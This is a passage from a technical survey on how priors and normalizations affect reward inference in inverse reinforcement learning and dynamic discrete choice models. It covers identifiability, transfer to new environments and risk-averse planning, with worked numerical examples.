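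In other applications the zero is only a convention. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that data cannot refute it without further restrictions, but that it may affect the model's predictions about changed circumstances. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) adds that it can affect other parameter estimates. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that the convention does not bias the predicted effect of adding a known amount to profits, but can bias the estimated effects of other policies enough to reverse their sign.

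*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) gives a general test for whether a quantity depends on the normalization. It doesn't if it has the same value for all equivalent parameters. If it varies among them, the data can't determine it for every true parameter value. In the paper's applications, market shares and marginal effects pass, but welfare levels and percentage changes in welfare generally fail. In the two-room table, the 86 per cent rate of choosing the better action passes, but V(warm) − V(cold) fails.

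### Reference states and zero-mean rewards

If rewards depend only on the state, the usual convention is to fix one state's reward at zero. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for the same human in a series of tasks. Each task adds a known reward to the human's unknown one. They show that two unknown rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. They therefore fix the reward of a reference state at zero and call what remains unidentified "merely representational and of no real consequence".

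Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policies in their tasks, but it can push rewards out of bounds. Amin and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and keep these bounds after fixing the reference state's reward at zero. A human with a reward of −1 in the reference state and 1 in another satisfies the original bounds. Adding 1 to both rewards brings the reference state to zero but raises the other to 2, which is out of bounds. Halving all the rewards would bring it back within bounds, but would also change how much the human's own preferences count against the task's reward.

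A prior on the remaining states' rewards adds a stronger assumption. Suppose there are ten states, the reference state is worth 0, and the other nine have independent uniform rewards on [−1, 1]. The reference state is then the best only if all nine others are negative, which has probability 1 in 512. If all ten rewards had the same independent uniform prior, this probability would be 1 in 10. So the observer has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the reference state is almost certainly neither the best nor the worst.

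Requiring the rewards to average zero does not single out any state, but the result depends on how the average weights them. If the warm room is worth 1 more than the cold one, equal weights give rewards of (−0.5, 0.5) for cold and warm. The demonstrator spends 86 per cent of its time in the warm room in the long run, so weighting by visits gives (−0.86, 0.14), which makes the demonstrator look like someone who mainly dislikes the cold. Neither normalization affects the optimal policy in these rooms, though the choice can matter to a risk-averse planner whose reference point moves with the offset.

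### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on the state because, they write, information about the value of actions is usually limited and they want to avoid overfitting. This assumption gives probability zero to almost every shaped version of a reward. In the two-room world, it leaves only the offset undetermined. State-only rewards are also the limiting case of the correlated Gaussian priors discussed earlier, where the rewards for different actions in the same state have a correlation of 1.

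Unlike fixing a reference action, assuming a state-only reward restricts the behaviour that the model can fit. With n states and k actions, a state-only reward has n values, and adding a constant to all of them leaves the advantages unchanged. The advantages can therefore vary in at most n − 1 independent ways, compared with n(k − 1) for general rewards. In a grid world with 100 states and 4 actions, the limit is 99 for state-only rewards and 300 for general rewards. In the two-room world, both actions in a room share the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. The worse action then has the same advantage in both rooms, −0.9 times the difference between the two room rewards. A Boltzmann demonstrator with a state-only reward must therefore choose the worse action equally often in both rooms. If a demonstrator chose it 14 per cent of the time in the cold room but 5 per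 cent in the warm room, no state-only reward would fit, whatever the value of β.

Kang compares the reference action with the state-only reward in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Fu and colleagues published in 2017. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learned policy, while the policy learns to resemble the expert. The classifier's score has the form

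g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h the shaping. If the policy ends up matching the expert and the classifier can do no better than guess, the score equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy π. As Kang points out, this is the same information that economists already get from the expert's choice frequencies. What the method adds is a way to split it into reward and shaping.

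Kang proves that g then equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Every state must also be a possible next state, and the next states must form a single connected group when we link any two that can be reached from the same state in one step. The two-room world meets the conditions on transitions. If g may also depend on the action, the full shaping ambiguity returns. With random transitions, the realized next state s′ varies even when s and a are fixed, so the score may be unable to equal log π(a|s). Replacing h(s′) with its expected value fixes this, but the split is still unique only if every function with the same expected next value under every action is constant.

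Anchoring needs none of these conditions, but it requires a known payoff for one action in every state. Kang prefers it for the rest of the lecture note because it identifies rewards that depend on actions. A Bayesian should choose whichever assumption is closer to the truth. For example, a careful driver may well dislike braking hard, whatever state the car ends up in, and a state-only reward can't express this unless the state description records the braking.

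### The bound that grows with the size of the world

A bound on rewards limits how far apart equivalent rewards can lie, as the uniform prior showed. With a fixed β, it also limits how reliable the demonstrator can be. The largest possible difference between the Q* values of two actions arises when one leads to a reward of Rmax at every step and the other to −Rmax at every step. The difference is then 2Rmax/(1 − γ), so the odds between two actions can never exceed

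exp(2βRmax / (1 − γ)).

Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampler converges quickly under a uniform prior if Rmax is of order 1/N, where N is the number of states. With N = 100, Rmax = 0.01, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.2, so the odds of choosing the better of two actions are at most 1.22, a probability of 55 per cent. (The cap is 1.20 with the state-only rewards that Ramachandran and Amir use, because the two actions then share their first reward.) No reward within these bounds can explain the two-room demonstrator, whose odds are 6. With 1,000 states and Rmax = 0.001, the cap falls to 1.02, so tying Rmax to 1/N implies that people choose less reliably in environments with more states.

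Only βQ* affects behaviour, so rewards between −0.01 and 0.01 with β = 1 are equivalent to rewards between −1 and 1 with β = 0.01. The bound on rewards therefore amounts to assuming that the demonstrator acts almost at random. Ramachandran and Amir say that the bound is "not really a restriction", since we can multiply the posterior-mean reward by any positive factor afterwards without changing its optimal policy. But this rescaling does not remove the assumption, because the sampler has already used the small rewards to calculate the likelihood. Raising β to 100 would remove it, but would also make the guarantee useless, because the running time in their proof contains a factor that would grow from e⁴⁰ to e⁴⁰⁰⁰ in this example.

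The proof also wrongly drops the likelihood's reward-dependent denominator. Without that denominator, adding a positive constant to every reward raises the likelihood, so the proof applies to a distribution that strongly favours high rewards. The proof can probably be repaired. With the denominator restored, each log-probability stays within 0.2 of its value under random choice, so the total over 100 observations varies by a bounded amount, as the proof requires. But this repair works because the bound keeps the demonstrator close to random.

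### Unit-length weights with a fixed β

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1. It says that this excludes only the all-zero reward, because any other reward can be rescaled. The constraint prevents a policy's loss from being made arbitrarily large by scaling up the reward. But when β is fixed, it also imposes a reward scale that could otherwise be inferred from behaviour.

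Suppose each room in the two-room world has its own weight. The weights must differ by 2/β for the demonstrator to choose the better action 86 per cent of the time. This table shows which weight vectors of unit length satisfy that condition.

| Assumed β | Difference needed | Weights for (cold, warm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 1 | all from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| 4 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) and (−0.75, −0.25) |
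| 100 | 0.02 | (0.49, 0.51) and (−0.51, −0.49) |

At β = 100, the observer concludes that the demonstrator either likes both rooms almost equally or dislikes both almost equally. Nothing in the behaviour supports either conclusion. The absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, and the difference between the weights can account for only 0.02 of that, so the offset makes up the rest.

The paper's 2017 experiment shows that the value of β (called c in the paper) matters in practice. In 200 random grids, a demonstrator took an optimal action 80 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. The method used the posterior to calculate an upper bound on how much a policy might lose. For β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate. At β = 50 they were often too low, which the paper attributes to treating the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices. If the length of the weights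 had not been fixed, smaller weights in the posterior could have compensated for too large a β.

### From a box to a sphere

Researchers may also start from a uniform prior on a box, with each weight between −1 and 1, and then scale the weights to length 1 (here the ordinary Euclidean length). All the points on a ray from the origin end up as the same unit vector. In k dimensions, the volume of a narrow cone around a ray grows with the kth power of its length. A ray along an axis leaves the box after a distance of 1, and a ray through a corner after a distance of √k. The density in a corner direction is therefore larger by a factor of

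(√k)ᵏ = k^(k/2),

which is 2 for two features and 100,000 for ten. An axis direction means that the demonstrator cares about a single feature, and a corner direction means that it cares about all features equally. So a prior that looks neutral on the box favours demonstrators with many equally strong concerns.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws weights uniformly from the surface where their absolute values add up to 1. It does this by drawing independent Laplace numbers and dividing each by the sum of their absolute values. Using the same comparison of directions, this prior favours an axis over a corner of the box by a factor of k^(k/2), the exact reverse of the box prior. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variances favour no direction.

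These factors compare the most extreme directions, and typical draws differ less. With ten features, the largest weight averages 19 per cent of the total absolute weight under the box construction and 29 per cent under the Laplace construction.

Fixing one weight at 1 instead of fixing the length creates a different bias. Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ has a standard normal prior. The second feature then has a 0.3 per cent chance of mattering more than three times as much as the first, compared with 20 per cent if all directions are equally likely. Demonstrators who barely care about the first feature need a very large w₂, and those who dislike the first feature are excluded. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* points out that, in binary choice models, fixing one coordinate breaks up the space of directions and sends part of it to infinity, so a sequence of estimates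 can converge under one normalization and diverge under another. Normalizing to the unit sphere avoids both problems.

### Why "given that the length is 1" is ambiguous

"A uniform prior with unit length" can mean scaling every draw from the box to length 1 or keeping only the draws whose length is already within a tiny margin of 1. These give different priors. Keeping only those draws makes all directions equally likely, because the box prior has the same density everywhere on the unit sphere. With ten features, scaling makes the density toward a corner of the box 100,000 times the density along an axis.

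Even the instruction to keep only the draws that satisfy a constraint can be ambiguous. An exact constraint usually has probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot condition on it directly. Instead, we have to condition on a thin layer around the constraint surface and let its thickness shrink to zero. The resulting distribution depends on how the thickness varies along the surface, which is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

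Setting a reference action's reward to zero does not by itself determine the prior on the other rewards. Suppose r₁ and r₂ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r₂ is the reference reward. We can impose r₂ = 0 by keeping only draws with |r₂| < ε, or only draws with |r₂/r₁| < ε, and letting ε shrink to zero. Both regions shrink to the line r₂ = 0, but they give r₁ different densities. The first region has the same width everywhere, so r₁ keeps its Gaussian density, proportional to exp(−r₁²/2). The second is wider where |r₁| is larger, so the density of r₁ becomes proportional to |r₁| exp(−r₁²/2), which is zero at r₁ = 0. The probability that |r₁| exceeds 1 is 32 per cent in the first case and 61 per cent in the second.

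Conditioning on observed behaviour avoids this ambiguity. As observations accumulate, the likelihood forms the layer around the true advantages. The likelihood depends only on A, so the layer's thickness doesn't vary with V, and p(V | A) is uniquely defined. When the observer imposes a constraint instead, no likelihood determines the layer, so the observer has to state a density on the constraint surface or a procedure for drawing from it.

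### Earlier algorithms as MAP estimates

Many algorithms choose among equivalent rewards with a regularizer, which is a penalty added to the quantity they minimize. Minimizing

loss(R) + λ × penalty(R)

is the same as maximizing exp(−loss(R)) × exp(−λ × penalty(R)). If we read the first factor as a likelihood and the second as a prior, the algorithm returns the MAP reward. A penalty on the sum of squared rewards corresponds to a Gaussian prior with λ = 1/(2σ²), and a penalty on the sum of absolute rewards to a Laplace prior with λ = 1/b.

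In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave three algorithms, two of which assume that the observer knows the complete policy. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), their objective favours rewards that make the demonstrated actions much better than the alternatives. It also bounds each reward by Rmax and can subtract λ times the sum of absolute rewards. This penalty encourages rewards that are nonzero in only a few states, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

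Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 2 states that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward for their own model with a Laplace prior. They don't print a proof. The penalty does match the Laplace prior, but the margin doesn't match the Boltzmann likelihood. With one state, two actions and γ = 0, Ng and Russell's approach maximizes

r₁ − r₂ − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|).

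For λ below 1, the answer is (Rmax, −Rmax), and for λ above 1 it is (0, 0). With Rmax = 3 and λ = 0.1, the two rewards differ by 6. They differ by only log 9 ≈ 2.2 under the Boltzmann likelihood with β = 1, one observation and the matching Laplace prior (b = 10), because the likelihood hardly improves once the demonstrated action is clearly better. Letting β grow without limit doesn't produce the equivalence either, because the Laplace prior peaks at the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. The theorem requires a likelihood whose logarithm grows in proportion to the margin.

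Choi and Kim allow for this by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with exp(βf), where f can be any measure of how well a reward fits the data. They then show that five earlier algorithms compute MAP rewards:

| Algorithm | Measure of fit f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | expert's value minus the optimal value | uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | the same, possibly squared | Gaussian |
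| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | smallest gain over the expert on any feature | uniform |
| Policy matching | minus the squared difference in action probabilities | uniform |
| Maximum entropy | log-probability of the trajectories | uniform |

The first row does not contradict Theorem 2, which concerns a different algorithm by Ng and Russell.

A uniform prior in this table doesn't make the algorithm neutral. If we know the expert's value exactly, the measure of fit in the first row is at most zero, and it reaches zero for every reward that makes the expert optimal. These rewards, including the all-zero reward, all tie, so bounds, starting points or further rules must decide between them. In the second row, the Gaussian prior breaks the tie in favour of the all-zero reward. Maximum margin planning avoids this answer with a loss function that requires a larger margin over policies that differ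 more from the expert's, but Choi and Kim's equivalence leaves out the loss function.

The split between likelihood and prior is also partly arbitrary. For exp(βf) to be a likelihood, its total over all possible data must be 1 for every reward. If the total is Z(R) instead, we must divide exp(βf) by Z(R) and multiply the prior by Z(R) to keep the algorithm's answer the same. An algorithm that Choi and Kim list with a uniform prior may therefore have a prior proportional to Z(R) once its likelihood is normalized, and this prior can strongly favour some rewards. The maximum-entropy method does not need this correction because its measure of fit is already a log probability.

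## When does the choice of prior change what the agent does?

A prior can greatly change the inferred reward without changing the agent's actions. Suppose the agent maximizes expected reward in the demonstrator's environment and the observations determine every advantage. All rewards with those advantages, and therefore their average, have the same optimal policies, so the agent acts the same way under any prior. If the demonstrator never errs and the observer has seen its choice in every state, the demonstrated policy is optimal for every reward in the optimality region, although other policies are also optimal for some of these rewards.

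This can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the same actions now lead to different states. The formula for equivalent rewards, R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE_old[V(s′)], can be rewritten as

R(s,a) = A(s,a) + γ(E_new[V(s′)] − E_old[V(s′)]) + (V(s) − γE_new[V(s′)]).

The last bracket is potential shaping in the new environment, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal there. The remaining terms are the old advantage plus a correction for how much better or worse the new destinations are than the old ones. The demonstrations determine A, but V comes from the prior. The correction is zero for any action whose transitions stay the same, and small if they change only a little.

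Because value is linear in the reward, an agent that maximizes expected reward needs only the mean of V given A. Two priors that give the same mean lead to the same actions in any new environment, however much their shapes differ.

### Swapping two destinations

In a small example, moving right from the start state leads to state y, moving left leads to state x, and the task then ends. Let a be the reward for moving right and b the reward at y. The observer knows that the other rewards are zero. With γ = 0.9, moving right is worth a + 0.9b and moving left is worth 0. If the observer learns from the demonstrator's choices that moving right is worth 1 more than moving left, then a + 0.9b = 1.

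If the destinations are swapped, so that right leads to x and left leads to y, moving right is worth a and moving left is worth 0.9b, which equals 1 − a. The margin in favour of right is therefore 2a − 1. The agent should go right only if a is above one half, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations.

| Prior and summary | a | b | Margin for right after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, MAP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
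| Gaussian, MAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.105 |
| Laplace with scale 1, posterior mean | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation of b 20 per cent larger, MAP | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| State-only reward | 0 | 1.11 | −1 |

All five rewards explain the original behaviour perfectly, but the agent goes left under the last two. Going right loses 1.1 × 0.9 ≈ 1 if the demonstrator cared only about reaching y, and going left loses 1 if the demonstrator just liked moving right.

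The Gaussian prior only weakly recommends going right after the swap. With σ = 1, the posterior probability that right is better is 53 per cent, and the recommendation reverses if the prior standard deviation of b is more than 11 per cent larger than that of a. The Laplace MAP looks much more decisive, with a margin of 1, but only because discounting makes b slightly less effective than a at explaining the behaviour. Explaining the whole preference takes a = 1 or b = 1.11, and the Laplace prior favours the smaller value. Averaging over the same posterior instead of taking its mode reduces the margin to 0.06.

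### Other cases where the prior matters

Even in the demonstrator's own environment, the prior can affect actions when data are scarce, as it did in the five-state chain. More observations of the same kind remove this effect, but they don't remove the prior's effect in the cases that follow.

A new environment may contain features that the demonstrator never encountered. Suppose an agent can cross a patch of ice or take a detour that lowers its total reward by 2. If the prior treats the weight on ice as independent of the other weights, the posterior mean of that weight is its prior mean. The agent crosses if this mean is 0 and takes the detour if it is −3. The width of the prior doesn't affect this choice unless the agent is risk-averse. If the prior links ice to a familiar feature, evidence about that feature also changes the estimate for ice. Suppose ice and gravel both have prior mean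 0 and equal variances, and the demonstrations show that gravel has a weight of −4. With a prior correlation of 0.8, the expected weight of ice is −3.2 and the agent takes the detour. With a correlation of 0.3, it is −1.2 and the agent crosses.

When the agent can end the task, adding a constant to every reward can change what it should do. In the two-room world, suppose the observer knows that rewards depend only on the room. The demonstrator's behaviour shows that a step in the warm room is worth 1 more than a step in the cold room, but not whether either reward is positive. With a uniform prior on [0, 3] for each room's reward, the posterior means are 1 for cold and 2 for warm, so staying warm forever is worth 20. With a uniform prior on [−3, 0], the means are −2 and −1, and staying warm forever is worth −10. If we give the agent a button that ends the task with a value of 0, it ignores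 the button under the first prior and presses it immediately under the second.

Adding a second, known reward makes the scale of the inferred reward matter. In the example with one state and two actions, the demonstrator chose action 1 in 88 per cent of cases, so r₁ − r₂ = 2/β. Suppose the agent now receives an extra 1.5 for action 2. If β = 1, action 1 is still better by 0.5, but if β = 2, action 2 is better by 0.5. An observer who knows β can therefore identify the better action under any prior on rewards, but one who doesn't needs a prior on β. If the demonstrator never errs, the observer learns only that r₁ is at least as large as r₂, so the size of the difference has to come from the prior.

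### What one environment can predict about another

Economists often estimate a reward to predict how people would respond to a new policy. They call such a prediction a counterfactual, and say it is identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same predicted response. Their results apply here because, as Kang proves, a standard dynamic discrete choice model and entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning give the same behaviour for the same reward, provided the random shocks and entropy bonus have matching scales.

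Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general test. Let F_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and choose any reference action J. Every reward that fits the observed choices satisfies

R_a = M_a R_J + c_a, where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹,

and c_a depends only on the choice probabilities and the transitions. R_J is free, so a prior has to supply it. If a policy multiplies the rewards for each action by a matrix H_a and perhaps adds known amounts, the new choice probabilities are identified exactly when

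H_a M_a = M̃_a H_J for every action a,

where M̃_a is M_a calculated with the new transitions. The condition makes the free part R_J cancel out of the prediction.

Adding a known amount to any reward passes this test, because every H_a is the identity matrix and the transitions stay the same. The amount must be fixed before anyone estimates the rewards. Removing an action also passes, because equivalent rewards still differ only by shaping on the remaining actions. If this also removes states, the new transitions must meet a further condition.

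Changing one action's reward by a percentage generally fails the test. In the two-action example, (2, 0) and (101, 99) fit the same behaviour. Cutting the reward for action 1 by 10 per cent gives (1.8, 0) and (90.9, 99), so action 1 is best under the first pair of rewards and action 2 under the second. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a proportional change can be identified only if it changes the rewards for all actions in a state by the same proportion. If that proportion differs between every pair of states, identification also requires that transitions not depend on the action, which rules out any dynamic problem of interest.

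If only the transitions change, the test requires M̃_a = M_a, so the old and new environments must have the same set of shaping terms, which is rarely true. The swapped destinations fail this requirement. A new action is safe if its reward is a weighted average of the old ones, with positive weights that add to 1, but a stop button with a fixed value of 0 is not defined that way.

These conditions concern choice probabilities, so they can fail even when the best action stays the same. After the swap, going right is the best action under both the Gaussian and Laplace MAP rewards. With β = 1, however, the predicted probability that the demonstrator goes right is 53 per cent under the Gaussian reward and 73 per cent under the Laplace reward. The requirements for identifying welfare effects are stricter still. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that these effects can remain unidentified even when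 the behavioural response is identified.

They show the practical consequences in a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. To estimate the model, a researcher has to restrict the entry cost, the fixed cost of operating or the scrap value on exit, usually by setting one of them to zero. With fixed costs set to zero, the model overestimates profits, so estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be high to explain why more firms don't enter and stay. A percentage subsidy on these inflated entry costs makes repeated entry and exit profitable, so the model exaggerates the subsidy's effects on turnover and welfare. With scrap values set to zero, estimated entry costs are too low or even negative, and the subsidy's predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

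Their second application uses a 2013 model by Scott of American farmland, in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops. Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure the value function, which choices alone can't reveal, and rejected Scott's restrictions. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax would cause.

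When a counterfactual isn't identified, the data may still limit it to a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies such ranges because only a narrow set of counterfactuals in these models has a single answer. In the swapped-destination example, if a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the margin for right can be anything from −0.8 to 1. The bounds rule out the state-only reward, but the agent still needs a further assumption to choose a direction.

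### How further environments shrink the class

Observing the demonstrator after the swap would settle the question directly. If right is then better by m, we have a − 0.9b = m as well as a + 0.9b = 1, and the two equations determine both rewards. The result of Cao and colleagues described at the start generalizes this: two sufficiently different environments reduce the equivalent rewards to those that differ by a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the requirement as a condition on the rank of a matrix. With n states and transition matrices P₀ and P₁, it is

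rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2n − 1,

where E copies each state's value once per action. Each block generates the n-dimensional set of shaping terms for one environment. Both sets contain the constant rewards, so the rank can't reach 2n. A rank of 2n − 1 means that they have nothing else in common. In the grid world with 100 states, a second suitable environment thus shrinks the class of equivalent rewards from 100 dimensions to one.

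Satisfying the rank condition isn't enough when data are limited. Suppose the second environment in our example swaps the destinations only 5 per cent of the time. The two margins then differ by 0.09b, compared with 1.8b for a complete swap. After 1,000 visits to the start state in each environment, with β = 1 and a true b of 1.11, the standard error of the estimate of b is about 1.1 for the occasional swap and 0.06 for the complete one. Only the complete swap lets us tell reliably whether b is above 0.56, where the best direction changes.

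Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a more extreme example with two states and two actions. The experts receive a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In both training environments, actions barely affect the next state, so the experts would behave almost identically whether they liked or disliked state 1. Both experts are therefore nearly optimal under the exact negative of the true reward, even though the rank condition holds. In a new environment where actions do matter, an agent with the negated reward loses about 4.81 in value.

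To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the principal angles between their sets of shaping terms. The smallest angle is always zero because of the shared constants. The second-smallest, θ₂, shows how close the sets come to sharing another direction. If two experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, an agent with that reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

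in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the environments and the allowed rewards. The bound assumes that every policy visits every state often enough. The constants can make the guarantee very weak, since with the usual entropy bonus the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid world with wind. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The agent then had to act either in a south wind or without wind but with its action labels shifted. Stronger winds increased θ₂ and improved transfer to both test environments, in line with the theory.

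For a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only to similar environments. Even if the expert is exactly optimal under the inferred reward, their bound still contains the term

2D² sin²(θ_max) / η,

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the largest distance between any two allowed rewards. D depends on the bounds that the researcher chose, so those bounds affect the guarantee as well as the estimate.

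*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which of the available environments the expert should demonstrate in next. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The bound on the loss in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is proportional to B², where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, and reflects parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. Only a different set of available environments can reduce the second term.

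Their experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments.

| How the expert's environments were chosen | Ten uniformly diverse environments | Ten unevenly diverse environments |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| All ten in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Most informative next | 0.029 | 0.126 |

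When all ten environments differ from each other to a similar degree, nearly all of the improvement comes from using several of them. Choosing among them matters more when some are nearly redundant. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the method often selected mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. These mazes are informative because an expert who moves at random in one shows that the reachable squares all have the same reward.

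Tasks with added rewards can also reveal the scale, even if the demonstrator never errs. Amin and colleagues build a task in which the human can stay in a state s or move to a reference state worth 0. If the known task reward for s is −0.4 and the human stays, the human's own reward for s is at least 0.4. Each further task halves the remaining range, and can do so for every state at once. Seven tasks determine rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. Only the added constant from their equivalence result remains undetermined. It does not affect the human's choices in their tasks, because those tasks never end, but it would matter in a new task with a stop button of fixed value.

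If the agent can't choose its tasks, it may never learn the full reward function, but an algorithm by Amin and colleagues still limits how often it fails. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid containing every reward function that is still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Whenever the resulting policy is more than ε worse than the human's, the human demonstrates the right one, and the algorithm discards the half of the ellipsoid that is inconsistent with the demonstration. With d unknown rewards, the human has to correct the agent at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) times, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The initial guess therefore determines early mistakes but can't cause an unlimited number of them, as long as the true reward function is in the initial set and the human keeps correcting the agent.

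The environment can also change because another agent behaves differently. Suppose a ranger patrols the north and south of a park equally often, and a poacher visits both equally often. Because both areas are equally risky, the poacher could be indifferent to patrols or terrified of them and still behave this way. If the ranger starts to patrol only the north, the two kinds of poacher will respond differently. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games, observing responses to one fixed policy can't guarantee a small loss, however many observations there are. Their method varies the policy to learn more about the opponent, and its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K observations.

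### Has anyone varied only the prior?

A direct test would combine several priors with the same demonstrations, likelihood and planner, change the transitions, and measure how much reward the resulting policies obtain. No published experiment appears to do this. Comparisons such as the one between Gaussian-process and linear rewards on new grids vary both the prior and the set of rewards the model can represent.

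The closest experiment is in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), which studies experts who know something the agent doesn't. In its main example, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The expert knows where the gold is and opens that door immediately. The agent doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger first. Since the expert never listens, its demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening.

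Vuorio and colleagues therefore give listening its own prior, with a mean of k* times the largest possible reward, and leave the rewards inferred from the demonstrations unchanged. Without this prior, the agent initially picked a door at random. Raising k* towards 1 made it listen longer and find the gold more often. At k* = 1, where listening is worth as much as the gold, it listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger grid world, a middle range of values produced about as much listening as a hand-written reward, while values outside that range produced too much or too little.

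This experiment shows that changing the prior can turn a useful policy into a useless one, even with the same demonstrations. But it changes what the agent can observe and leaves the effects of its actions the same. It also varies the mean reward of only a few states that the researchers selected in advance, so we can't infer from it how often a choice between priors such as Gaussian and Laplace would change an agent's actions in a realistic new environment.

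## Why do risk-averse policies depend on the scale and offset of the prior?

An agent that maximizes expected reward uses only the posterior mean and ignores the spread around it. This can seem too risky for a robot that might encounter something dangerous, so several researchers have proposed planners that also use the spread. A worst-case planner scores each policy by its return under the least favourable reward the observer still considers possible. A CVaR planner scores each policy by its average return over the worst fraction of the posterior, such as the worst 5 per cent.

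Risk-averse planners take into account the spread of the posterior over rewards, not just its mean. Where the observed behaviour doesn't identify the reward, that spread comes from the prior, so these planners depend on features of the prior, such as its scale and offset, that an expected-reward agent can ignore.

### The scale of an unseen feature

Suppose an agent can take a familiar route, worth 0, or a shortcut that gains g but crosses a feature that never appeared in the demonstrations. The prior on the feature's weight w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independent of everything else. The demonstrations contain no information about w, so this is also the posterior. The shortcut is worth g + w. The worst 5 per cent of a Gaussian lies on average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so the shortcut's CVaR is

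g − 2.06σ.

The risk-averse agent takes the shortcut only if g exceeds 2.06σ. For g = 1, it takes the shortcut if σ = 0.4 but not if σ = 0.5. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes it in both cases.

The smallest gain for which the agent crosses also depends on the shape of the prior. This table gives that gain for three priors with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ.

| Prior on the unseen weight | CVaR at the worst 5% | CVaR at the worst 1% |
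|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.65σ | 1.71σ |
| Gaussian | 2.06σ | 2.67σ |
| Laplace | 2.34σ | 3.47σ |

A worst-case planner with a Gaussian prior would never take the shortcut, whatever the value of g, because w has no lowest possible value. In practice, researchers draw a finite set of rewards from the posterior and use the worst of them. The lowest of 10 Gaussian draws is on average 1.54σ below the mean, compared with 2.51σ for 100 draws and 3.24σ for 1,000, so drawing more samples makes the agent more cautious.

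Doubling both g and σ leaves the CVaR decision unchanged, so the decision depends only on their ratio. The prior sets σ, but the agent infers g from the demonstrator's choices about familiar features, which determine only the product βg. Suppose βg = 2 and σ = 1. An agent that assumes β = 1 infers g = 2 and refuses the shortcut, while one that assumes β = 0.5 infers g = 4 and takes it.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't reduce the penalty, so the agent with the shortcut stays as cautious as its prior made it. Risk aversion about the transitions does decrease with experience, because every step the agent takes is evidence about how its actions affect the world. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when an agent is uncertain about the transitions, the CVaR-adjusted value starts below the ordinary value but converges to it as data accumulate.

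### The offset that no choice reveals

Now take g = 1 and σ = 1. The shortcut's CVaR is 1 − 2.06 = −1.06 and the familiar route's is 0, so the agent refuses. Suppose the prior also allows for an unknown amount that is added to the value of every route, independent of w, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. This common offset can't affect any comparison between routes, so no behaviour could reveal it. But it changes both CVaRs:

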